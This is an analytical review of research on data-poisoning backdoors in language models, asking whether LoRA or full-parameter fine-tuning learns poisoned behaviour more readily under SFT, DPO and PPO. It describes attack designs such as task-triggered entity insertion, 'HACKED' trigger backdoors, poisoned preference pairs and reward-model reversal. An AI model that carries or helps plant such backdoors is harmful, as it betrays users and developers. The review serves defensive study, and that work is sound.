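LoRA's small number of directions can also support the opposite prediction, that LoRA should learn the attacker's behavior more readily than full-parameter training does from the same data. On this view, a poisoned signal keeps a larger share of the update when training has only a few directions to work with than when it spreads the change over every weight. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found attack success about nine times higher under LoRA. That gap is too large to be noise, but the full-parameter models in the comparison may have learned too little of anything.

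### What a larger share would mean

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. Suppose full-parameter training produces an update with one poison component of strength 3 and 100 clean components of strength 1. The squared strengths add up to the squared size of the update, so the poison accounts for 9 out of 109, or 8%. The best rank-4 approximation of this update keeps only the four strongest components, here the poison and three clean ones, so the poison accounts for 9 out of 12, or 75%.

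If the poison had a strength of 0.5, the same approximation would drop it entirely. Low rank can therefore concentrate poison or exclude it, depending on whether the poison is among the strongest components. Poisoned examples that all push the model toward one word could well produce a strong component, because their effects add up, while clean examples from many tasks pull in many directions. (LoRA doesn't compute the best approximation of the full update, so the example only illustrates the idea.)

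The first training step favors neither outcome. Shuttleworth and colleagues derived that step for both methods under plain gradient descent. With η as the learning rate and G as the gradient for a weight matrix, the updates are:

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A$$

G is the sum of a clean part and a poisoned part. While A is still random, it shrinks both parts equally on average, so any concentration of the poison has to happen later, as A and B adapt to the data.

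A larger share also doesn't make a backdoor stronger by itself. In the example, an input that points along the poison's input direction produces a change of strength 3 with or without the 100 clean components, because the components of an SVD are perpendicular. The share matters only if something limits the total size of the update, such as a low learning rate or a small number of steps. Spreading a limited change over more directions would then leave less for the poison. But more training should reverse that dilution, so the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from ordinary undertraining.

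### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

Sun and colleagues (a different group from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer) studied supervised fine-tuning without triggers. Their attacker wants the model to mention a chosen entity whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and to behave normally on everything else. The type of request works much like a trigger, though this isn't strictly a backdoor because the attacker adds no word or phrase to the prompt.

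The training set contained 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and 10 poisoned examples of the target task. Each poisoned response mentioned an entity, which was a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer. The attacker asked for either one fixed term, such as "Guatemala", or any member of the category, and the responses mentioned it once or five times, which makes 16 versions of the attack. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned responses, and Gemma-2-9B rated how naturally the entity fitted in. Sun and colleagues ran the attacks on 12 models with LoRA and on three of these with full-parameter training as well, always for six epochs. Attack success is the share of 500 test responses that contain the entity.

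| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 9.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| LoRA, attention only | 41.1% | 47.9% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| LoRA, attention and MLP | 44.1% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the same three models average 38.9% with LoRA, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Repeating the LoRA experiments with three samples of the data gave standard deviations below 7 points. Both kinds of variation are much smaller than the 38-point gap.

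The full-parameter figures may even overstate what those models learned from the poison, since some of the 4.7% could be coincidence. One of the fixed terms is "birds", which appears in many ordinary poems, and some versions of the attack count any year from 1970 to 2025 as a success. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never mentioned the entities on clean tasks, but "birds" is more likely to appear in a poem than in those tasks.

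### Does dilution explain the gap?

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to "signal dilution". They argue that LoRA concentrates the update in a low-rank subspace, where the poison keeps enough relative influence, while full-parameter training spreads the update over all the weights.

The paper points to a related experiment on the training loss, which usually covers only the response tokens. When the loss also covered the instruction tokens, average attack success under LoRA fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller for Gemma-2-9B (33.5% to 26.3%) than for Qwen-2-7B (37.1% to 4.4%).

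That result fits dilution in a straightforward sense, because the instructions contain no poisoned content and training on them lowers the poison's share of the gradient. Unfreezing more weights doesn't lower that share. At the start of training, a given matrix receives gradients from the same examples in the same proportions whether or not the matrix next to it is frozen. The loss experiment therefore provides little support for the dilution account of full-parameter training.

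Comparing the two kinds of adapter tests the argument more directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-64 adapters on the attention matrices have 54.5 million parameters, and adding the MLP matrices raises this to 167.8 million. If spreading the update over more weights weakened the poison, tripling the number of trained parameters should have lowered attack success. Attack success fell by 4.5 points on Llama but rose by 4.5 on Qwen and 3.0 on Gemma, so the average hardly changed.

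This counts against dilution but doesn't rule it out. Each matrix still had only 64 directions, and full-parameter training of the same model updates about 48 times as many parameters as the larger adapter does. Dilution could occur within each matrix and become noticeable only at much higher ranks.

In experiments that vary the rank, attacks have so far worked better at higher ranks, which is evidence against this possibility. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a supervised attack that makes code models write vulnerable code when the prompt contains a trigger. Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 increased attack success, which the paper attributes to higher ranks being closer to full-parameter training. If that explanation were right, full-parameter training would be more vulnerable than LoRA. Lelle's backdoor was also weaker at rank 8 than at rank 16, and the classifiers in Liang and colleagues'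 experiments became easier to backdoor as the rank rose.

All three results could partly reflect how fast adapters learn at different ranks, since none of the studies tuned the learning rate for each rank. Still, the concentration hypothesis predicts that attack success will fall as rank rises, and none of the studies found that.

### Undertraining as the rival explanation

Sun and colleagues used one learning rate for each method, 10⁻⁵ for full-parameter training and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. The tenfold ratio is sensible given Thinking Machines' results, but one or both rates could still be too low for such a short run.

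Six passes through 1,010 examples make 6,060 training examples, counting repeats. The paper doesn't give a batch size, but the run would have about 380 steps at 16 examples per batch and about 95 at 64. Each Adam step is about the size of the learning rate, so full-parameter training could shift a weight by at most about 0.004 in 380 steps, or 0.001 in 95. The actual shift would be smaller because successive steps partly cancel. The entries of A and B could move ten times as far.

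The paper reports comparable utility for the two methods, but this does not rule out undertraining. Sun and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the original model. A model that had learned nothing during fine-tuning would show no damage. The table gives the change from each original model's score, in percentage points.

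| Model | Method | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | +0.1 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full-parameter | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | −1.1 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full-parameter | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | LoRA | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Full-parameter | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The average absolute change in score was 0.8 points under LoRA and 0.4 under full-parameter training. The models trained with full-parameter updates stayed closer to their starting point in six of the nine comparisons. Gemma was the main exception, and it also had the highest attack success of the three models under full-parameter training. Undertraining would produce this result, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

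The paper doesn't report scores on the 20 clean tasks, which would show whether the full-parameter models had learned what the other 1,000 examples were supposed to teach. To settle most of the question, an experimenter could raise the full-parameter learning rate, or train for longer, until held-out loss on the clean tasks equals LoRA's, and then measure attack success. A rise to around 40% would mean that undertraining explains the gap. If attack success stayed near 5%, dilution would become much more plausible. A figure in between, say 20%, would suggest that both contribute.

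It would also help to know the loss on the ten poisoned responses. A full-parameter model might fit those responses closely and still not mention Guatemala in new poems. In that case, it would have memorized the examples without generalizing from them, and more training might not help.

### Intruder dimensions

Research on clean fine-tuning gives the concentration hypothesis some independent support. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the SVD of each weight matrix before and after training, and found that LoRA often adds strong new directions that full-parameter training does not. They call these directions intruder dimensions, and count a singular vector of the tuned matrix as one if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

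For example, a 4 by 4 matrix might have the four coordinate axes as its singular vectors, with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an update changes the strengths to 4.2, 3.1, 2 and 1, the directions stay the same, so there is no intruder. If the update instead adds a single component of strength 10 along (½, ½, ½, ½), which points equally along all four axes, the strengths become about 12.6, 3.6, 2.5 and 1.3. The strongest direction then has a cosine similarity of at most 0.58 with any of the old ones, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.6.

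In four dimensions, every vector has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with at least one of the four axes. In 4,096 dimensions, that minimum falls to about 0.016, so a new direction can be almost unrelated to everything in the original matrix.

Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly looked at the ten strongest directions in each matrix. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256, but a model trained on math at rank 2,048 had none. Full-parameter training almost never produced them. The same pattern appeared in RoBERTa-base models that reached about the same accuracy with both methods, so it doesn't depend on one method having learned the task better. In Llama 2 7B trained on code, however, the two methods looked very similar once the count included weaker directions.

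Settings other than rank also affect the number of intruder dimensions. Raising the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter produced more of them, with similar final accuracy. When α was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions. Freezing A and training only B produced far fewer, which suggests that multiplying two trained matrices helps create them.

In the RoBERTa experiments, the learning rate also varied with rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate constant and set α to twice the rank, so the learning rate at rank 1 was 64 times that at rank 64. This keeps the first updates about the same size, but it lets each direction of a low-rank adapter grow much faster. Part of the apparent effect of rank may therefore come from the learning rate. The Llama 2 results are less open to this objection because Biderman and colleagues,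 who trained those models, had tuned the learning rates.

The adapters in *PoisonForge* had rank 64 and α = 128, and Llama 2 7B developed intruders at that rank, so Sun and colleagues' models may well have had them too. It is unclear whether these directions would carry the poison. In a rank-256 model trained on math, Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the math test fell by only 0.1%, while a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning disappeared. The model therefore didn't need those intruders at full strength to retain what it had learned, and the same could be true of a backdoor.

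Nobody appears to have directly linked intruder dimensions to backdoors. The obvious test is to scale down these dimensions in a poisoned LoRA model and see whether the attack success rate falls faster than accuracy on the clean task.

### Leading directions in poisoned adapters

The closest evidence comes from attempts to detect poisoned adapters without running them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of rank-16 adapters on three small models. The poisoned ones responded to a trigger, such as the token "cf", with the word "HACKED". A detector that used five statistics from each of four attention matrices correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each model.

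Concentration, the update's largest singular value divided by the sum of all its singular values, was one of the more useful statistics for telling poisoned adapters from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on the three models, while the overall size of the update scored only 0.57 to 0.61. Poisoned adapters generally had a larger share of their update in the leading direction.

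For Llama-3.2-3B, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also translated the leading direction of one attention matrix into words and looked for variants of "HACK" among the top 20 words. These never appeared in clean adapters. The first variant ranked about fifth on average at a poison rate of 5%, and about tenth at 3%. At 1%, the rate in *PoisonForge*, variants were almost never in the top 20. A backdoor can therefore dominate an adapter's leading direction, but at low poison rates it usually didn't. "HACKED" is also about the simplest behavior an attacker could choose, and a subtler one might be harder to find in a single direction.

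Lelle also found that backdoors can be detected from the weights, but with a different signal. The tests covered measures of concentration, update size and the balance between A and B, and simple size statistics separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, size was among the weakest signals. Both studies examined only adapters, so they can't show whether the same backdoor would have been less concentrated under full-parameter training.

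### Why the two supervised comparisons disagree

Sun and colleagues found LoRA far more vulnerable than full-parameter training, but Liang and colleagues found it less vulnerable. Their experiments differed in almost every respect except the ratio between the learning rates. The table describes Liang and colleagues' main experiments.

| | Sun and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Text generators, 7 to 9 billion parameters | BERT-large classifier |
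| What sets off the behavior | The type of task | A string of symbols added to the text |
| Clean examples of the target task | None | Most of the training set |
| Length of training | 6,060 example presentations | Up to 80,000 example presentations |
| Learning rate, full-parameter | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ at low rank |
| Default LoRA rank and α | 64 and 128 | 8 and 16 |
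| Measure | Share of responses that contain the entity | Classification scores on triggered text |

The length of training could reverse the result. Liang and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps, enough for full-parameter training to move each weight by up to about 0.03. For the models in *PoisonForge*, the limit is 0.001 to 0.004 at the batch sizes considered above. These are crude upper limits on very different models, but they suggest that Liang and colleagues gave their full-parameter models far more opportunity to learn the poison. If full-parameter models learn the attack later than LoRA models but eventually learn it better, LoRA will appear more vulnerable in short experiments and less vulnerable in long ones.

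The number of poisoned examples has an effect in the same direction. SST-2, one of the datasets Liang and colleagues used, has about 67,000 training examples, so a poison rate of 1% means about 670 poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues used ten. A method that learns slowly is more likely to miss a pattern that appears in only ten examples.

The absence of a trigger could also reverse the result, even with well-tuned learning rates. Liang and colleagues' classifier had to treat two nearly identical texts differently because one contained a few extra symbols, while thousands of clean examples taught it the ordinary answer. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned examples were the only poems in the training set, so no clean poems contradicted them. A broad habit, such as working a country into every poem, may be easier to capture in a few strong directions than a narrow exception. If so, LoRA could be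 more vulnerable to attacks that teach a broad habit and less vulnerable to those that rely on a trigger.

Differences in rank and measurement are less likely explanations. Given the trend Liang and colleagues found, raising the rank from 8 to 64 should bring LoRA closer to full-parameter training, not far past it. The two measures have different scales, but both respond to a stronger attack, so switching between them could change the size of the gap without changing which method the attack affects more.

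The generative test by Liang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the dilution hypothesis, that full-parameter training generally dilutes poison to insignificance. With full-parameter training and a poison rate of 2%, their LLaMA-3.2-3B reached an attack success rate of at least 87% in all three attacks. Something particular to *PoisonForge* kept attack success down to 4.7%, and the simplest candidate explanation is a short run at a low learning rate.

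If the gap remained in a matched comparison, it would undercut Bowen and colleagues' expectation that full-parameter training would give similar results to LoRA. An experimenter could test this by running both attacks, one with a trigger and one without, on the same model using each training method, and saving checkpoints throughout training. If full-parameter training overtook LoRA late in training on both attacks, the length of training would explain the disagreement. If LoRA stayed ahead only on the attack without a trigger, the type of attack would be the better explanation.

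## From poisoned preferences to generated text under DPO and PPO

The comparisons by Liang and colleagues and in *PoisonForge* used supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the poisoned response. Preference training is less direct. DPO teaches a model to favor one response over another, and a model can learn that preference and still rarely write the poisoned response. Under PPO, the preference labels affect the language model only through a reward model. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) treats backdoors under RLHF and DPO as a single vulnerability, but low rank could help or hinder them at different points in each method.

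Nobody appears to have published a comparison of LoRA and full-parameter training on poisoned preference pairs. The evidence comes from experiments on poisoned DPO with LoRA alone, clean RLHF with both methods, and harmful fine-tuning without a backdoor.

### Learning a ranking without learning the text

Suppose an attacker wants a model to criticize artificial intelligence whenever a prompt mentions it. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response is critical and the rejected one gives the same information neutrally. Before training, the model has a 2% chance of writing the critical response and an 8% chance of writing the neutral one. (Any particular long response has a far smaller probability, but the arithmetic is the same.) The table shows two possible results of DPO with β = 0.1.

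| | Before training | Both responses fall | Critical response rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical response (preferred) | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Neutral response (rejected) | 8% | 0.05% | 2% |
| All other responses | 90% | 98.95% | 58% |
| Preferred divided by rejected | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| SFT loss on the preferred response | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.92 |

Both results multiply the ratio between the two responses by 80, so the DPO margin grows by log 80, or 4.38, and the loss is identical. But the model writes the critical response half as often as before in the first case and twenty times as often in the second. The SFT loss would rise in the first case, because it depends only on the probability of the preferred response.

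The gradient shows how both probabilities can fall. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes the DPO gradient as a weight multiplied by the difference between two gradients, one for the log-probability of each response. Call these *g_w* for the winner and *g_l* for the loser. A small gradient descent step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

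If the gradients don't overlap, the winner's log-probability rises and the loser's falls. But if the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the winner and 2 for the loser, and the overlap is 1.2, the winner's log-probability changes by −0.2 and the loser's by −0.8, so both fall while the margin grows by 0.6. A large overlap is plausible when the two responses have nearly the same meaning. An SFT step on the winner avoids this problem because it changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to ‖*g_w*‖², which is never negative.

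### Nearly perfect rankings, few poisoned answers

Wu and colleagues used pairs of this kind in their LoRA DPO experiment, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. To test whether the models had learned the poisoned preference, they counted the poisoned training pairs in which each model gave the critical response a higher probability than the neutral one. They measured attack success on new prompts about AI.

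| | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the poisoned preference | 6.50% | 98.70% | 1.30% | 99.60% |
| Attack success on held-out prompts | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Helpfulness score | 39.4% | 40.4% | 58.2% | 76.5% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's relative objective may explain the low attack success. General undertraining doesn't explain Qwen's result well, because its helpfulness score rose by 18 points while attack success rose by 6. Pythia showed the opposite pattern, with almost no gain in helpfulness and a much stronger backdoor. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between the models could be partly due to chance.

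The experiment changes two things at once, though. It measures ranking on training pairs and writing on new prompts, so part of the gap could be ordinary memorization. For Qwen, the available figures are:

| | Prompts from training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the critical response higher | 99.6% | Not reported |
| Writes a critical response | Not reported | 7% |

If Qwen also ranked 99% of new pairs as the attacker wanted, it would have learned to prefer the attacker's answers in general but not to write them. If that figure were close to its starting value of 1.3%, the model would have memorized the training pairs without learning a general preference. It would also help to know how often the model writes critical answers to its training prompts, since a model that does so for those prompts but not for new ones has probably memorized the training data.

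*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), a study of LoRA DPO on clean data, reports preference accuracy, implicit reward margin and divergence from the reference model on 300 held-out prompts, and evaluates generated text separately on another 1,000. It uses Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so an experimenter could run the same measurements on poisoned models of similar size.

The starting checkpoint may also matter. Wu and colleagues began with public models that had gone through clean SFT. If a developer first ran SFT on the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones, the model would learn to write them before DPO began. Attack success might then be much higher, even if DPO contributed only the ranking.

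### Would full-parameter training narrow the gap?

Wu and colleagues did not test full-parameter DPO. Their LoRA adapters already ranked nearly every poisoned training pair as intended, so full-parameter training could hardly improve the ranking. It could still affect whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely, and whether the preference extends to new prompts.

Full-parameter training uses the same loss as LoRA, so the loss alone doesn't make it more likely to produce a model that writes the poisoned response. The overlap between *g_w* and *g_l* could differ between the methods, but early in training a LoRA adapter of moderate rank should roughly preserve the overlap found in full-parameter training, for the reason Malladi and colleagues give. A very low rank would make the overlap noisier, but the noise could either raise or lower the probability of the preferred response.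 The two methods could diverge later in training.

Memorization could make full-parameter training less effective for the attacker. A model with more freedom to fit each pair might rank all the training pairs correctly without learning the rule that connects them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) relies on this idea in a DPO experiment without poisoned data. It trains a rank-1 adapter with 0.02% of the model's parameters, so that the model has to learn a skill common to eight environments instead of memorizing each one, and reports that learning remained effective.

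That adapter may still have had ample capacity to memorize. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.02% is 1.4 million parameters, which could store more than a million arbitrary labels at 0.8 bits per parameter. So restricting the adapter to rank 1 doesn't guarantee that a model learns the general rule, though it may slow memorization.

Full-parameter training could also help the attacker simply by learning more. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on a model about the size of GPT-2, using paraphrase detection and Shakespearean sonnet continuation. Full fine-tuning consistently beat LoRA at matched training depth, while DPO added only small gains to strong SFT. The tasks were clean and the model was very small, so these results are weak evidence on whether full-parameter training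 would make a 7-billion-parameter model write more poisoned answers.

LoRA doesn't make the gap inevitable, either. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of their brand and politics attacks in generated text, and the attacks averaged 82 points on one model trained with LoRA DPO. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain low attack success in another LoRA experiment.

### The reward model has to learn an interaction

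In PPO, the poison can fail at two main points. The reward model may not learn to score the attacker's behavior highly when the trigger is present, or the policy may then produce that behavior too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The reward model has to learn to reverse the order of the responses when the trigger is present, which is harder than recognizing the trigger. Suppose it gives a refusal a score of 2 and a harmful answer a score of 0. If the trigger adds 3 points to every response, the scores become 5 and 3, and the refusal still scores 2 points higher. Such a bonus cancels out in Bradley-Terry training. The trigger has to change the scores by different amounts, for instance to 0 for the refusal and 2 for the harmful answer.

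Lelle's classifier had an easier task, because one shift toward the label "benign" could make it miss a prompt injection. An adapter that can learn such a shift may not learn a reversal as easily, so a rank sufficient for a backdoored classifier may not be sufficient for a backdoored reward model. A low rank might still be enough for a reversal, because the frozen model already combines information from the prompt and the response, and a small change might redirect that process.

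If the adapter's low rank prevents it from learning the reversal, the poisoned pairs lose most of their influence on the policy. If the adapter learns the reversal only partially, the reward model may score harmful answers higher for some triggered requests and lower for others. The policy would then receive an inconsistent signal, even with full-parameter training at the next stage.

### The policy has to find the behavior

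During PPO, a poisoned reward model can reinforce only the responses that the policy generates. Suppose each batch contains 256 prompts and 5% of them, about 13, include the trigger. If the policy gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 triggered prompts, such an answer appears about once every 78 batches. If it gives a harmful answer to one in ten, more than one appears per batch on average.

The SFT stage can therefore matter even if it doesn't create a working backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's supervised models, trained on poisoned responses, did not reliably respond to the trigger on unfamiliar prompts, but occasional harmful answers might still have given PPO something to reinforce. A low-rank SFT adapter would slow the attack if it made these answers rarer and speed it up if it learned them more readily.

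The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a weaker barrier than it may seem. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and refuses otherwise, the best solution to the PPO objective raises that to 50% once the harmful answer's reward advantage reaches:

$$\beta \log \frac{0.999}{0.001} \approx 6.9\,\beta$$

At β = 0.02, this difference is only 0.14, which gives the harmful answer a 53% chance of being preferred under a Bradley-Terry reward model. Some PPO code rescales the rewards, which would change the number. Training doesn't necessarily reach this solution, especially if the harmful answer almost never appears. So the number of useful samples and the length of training may limit the attack more than the penalty does.

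Low rank could also affect the value model. If the value model doesn't detect the trigger, it may predict the usual high score for refusals. When the poisoned reward model scores them low, the score falls below the prediction, and PPO pushes the policy away from refusing. A value model that detected the trigger would predict the low score, so the push would be weaker. An adapter too limited to detect the trigger could therefore help the attacker in the value model, although it would hinder them in the reward model.

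Finally, the policy has to make its behavior depend on the trigger. If an adapter can't separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, PPO has to balance rewards for harmful answers on a few prompts against rewards for refusals on the rest. The policy would then probably refuse even when the trigger is present, though it could also sometimes give harmful answers without the trigger. Thinking Machines' rank-1 result on math problems shows that reinforcement learning can work at very low rank, but those runs didn't require the policy to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

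An experimenter could find out which stage matters by testing all four combinations of LoRA and full-parameter training for the reward model and the policy. If switching the reward model from LoRA to full-parameter training changed attack success but switching the policy did not, the difference would come from learning the poisoned preference. The reverse result would suggest that the policy was the limiting stage.

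### LoRA and full-parameter training in clean RLHF

Early comparisons generally found that LoRA performed as well as full-parameter training in clean RLHF. In 2023, Sun and colleagues, who had only two A100s, trained LLaMA 7B using PPO with rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. Their model won 47.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while the published full-parameter checkpoint won 46.7% and the SFT model won 37.0%.

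The test had 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, and the 0.8-point gap between the two PPO models could easily be noise. The training lengths also differed, as Sun and colleagues reported results after 100 steps, while the published checkpoint had trained for the equivalent of 40. Lowering the scaling factor α from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about 6 points, which is more than the gap between the methods.

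Sun and colleagues also found that removing the divergence penalty did no harm, with a win rate of 48.2%. They suggest that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to the reference model because most weights stay frozen. LoRA also largely avoided the loss of factual accuracy that they associate with PPO. If LoRA does keep the policy close to the reference model, it might also limit how far a poisoned reward can move the policy from its usual behavior. But they did no full-parameter run of their own, so they couldn't show that LoRA made the penalty unnecessary.

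In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models and policies with both LoRA and full-parameter training, and compared the two methods separately for each. They put adapters on the attention matrices and used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The table gives some of their results for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three text models they trained.

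| Model in training | Task and measure | Full-parameter | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Harmlessness, accuracy | 76.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Reward model | Helpfulness, accuracy | 83.2% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Policy | Harmlessness, share of harmless answers | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Policy | Helpfulness, win rate | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Policy | Reddit summaries, win rate | 87% | 86.5% | 85% |
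| Policy | Operating a phone, accuracy | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

Rank had little consistent effect on the reward models. On harmlessness, ranks 4 and 8 reached about 79%, higher than lower ranks, higher ranks and full-parameter training. Policies were more sensitive to rank on some tasks. For operating a phone, the rank-1 policy scored 77.7%, the same as the SFT model, so by this measure reinforcement learning had not improved it.

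LoRA compared less well with full-parameter training on the smallest model. Sidahmed and colleagues describe its policies there as marginally worse, but its win rate on Reddit summaries was 31.7%, against 48.4% with full-parameter training. LoRA did better on the phone task, at 14.6% against 11.7%.

These accuracies are too coarse to reveal a difference in poisoning. If 0.5% of the test pairs contained a trigger, a reward model that reversed all of them would lose at most 0.5 points of accuracy. The harmlessness scores varied by about 4 points between ranks.

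In their policy experiments, Sidahmed and colleagues gave every policy on a task the same fixed reward model. This is a good way to isolate the effect of LoRA on the policy, but it means the results don't show what happens when a LoRA reward model makes different errors from a full-parameter one and the policy learns to exploit them.

### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined how full-parameter preference training changes a model's weights. They compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO and PPO, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not measurably changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

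When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with full-parameter DPO, 81.4% of its weights didn't change, but the update matrices had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A LoRA adapter typically changes nearly every entry of a matrix by a small amount, but its update has low rank. At first glance, this suggests that LoRA can't reproduce what full-parameter DPO does.

But rank is a poor measure of how much a low-rank adapter would miss. A 4096 by 4096 matrix with one nonzero entry in each row and column has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero. Rank also counts a direction with a strength of 0.001 the same as one with a strength of 10, so an update could have full rank while a few directions account for almost all of its effect on the model. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures don't show how strong the directions are.

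Rounding further complicates the measurement. The checkpoints were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 may disappear when the trainer saves the model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a common choice for reinforcement learning, Adam would need about 60 steps in the same direction to produce a change that appears in the saved weights. Some of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have changed by less than the format can represent. Rounding also alters each entry separately, which can give a low-rank update a high measured rank.

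Mukherjee and colleagues then reran DPO, updating only the weights that the full-parameter run had changed. In the two final models, 94% of the weights matched within the original tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and all matched within 10⁻⁴. The restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests, and the unrestricted one averaged 40.3%. Updating the frozen weights therefore wasn't necessary for the clean task, but identifying them had required a full-parameter run.

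They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text similar to what the model already writes. But under DPO, an attacker can supply text the model would almost never write, and learning it could require changing more weights. PPO trains on the policy's own responses, so its updates might remain sparse even when the reward model is poisoned. Comparing the weights after clean and poisoned runs would test this, preferably with checkpoints saved at higher precision.

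### Harmful fine-tuning with both methods

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with full-parameter training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The attacker controls the fine-tuning and wants the model to answer harmful requests in general, so there is no trigger. The harmful scores below are the share of responses that a classifier judged unsafe on two sets of harmful requests, and GSM8K measures how well the model still solves math problems.

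| Training | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 7.75% | 5.75% | 89.4% |
| SFT, full-parameter | 38.25% | 65.50% | 33.2% |
| SFT, LoRA at the same learning rate | 36.50% | 63.58% | 49.6% |
| SFT, LoRA at ten times that rate | 41.00% | 66.45% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, full-parameter | 45.00% | 78.59% | 89.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 45.00% | 77.64% | 87.8% |

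With SFT, LoRA had a slightly lower harmful score than full-parameter training at the same learning rate and a slightly higher one at ten times that rate. The higher rate also removed most of LoRA's advantage on math problems.

Reinforcement learning produced almost identical harmful scores with LoRA and full-parameter training, and the StrongREJECT gap corresponds to 3 of 313 prompts. LoRA used ten times the full-parameter learning rate in these runs, which is close to the ratio Thinking Machines recommend, but Feng and colleagues did not report a search for the best rate for each method. The LoRA model was about as willing to answer as the full-parameter model but somewhat less accurate. On specialist questions with a malicious framing, it answered 55.02% correctly, compared with 65.34% for the full-parameter model.

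This is evidence that low rank doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from changing a model's safety behavior. A backdoor would be harder to learn, because the model would have to keep refusing ordinary harmful requests and comply only after the trigger. The model also gave some harmful answers before the attack, so reinforcement learning had examples to reward from the start.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, found that DPO on Llama-3.1-8B led to higher attack success with LoRA (84.56%) than with full-parameter training (63.33%). However, their experiment concerns a user's own fine-tuning data, not a backdoor.

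## Whether defense results carry over to full-parameter models

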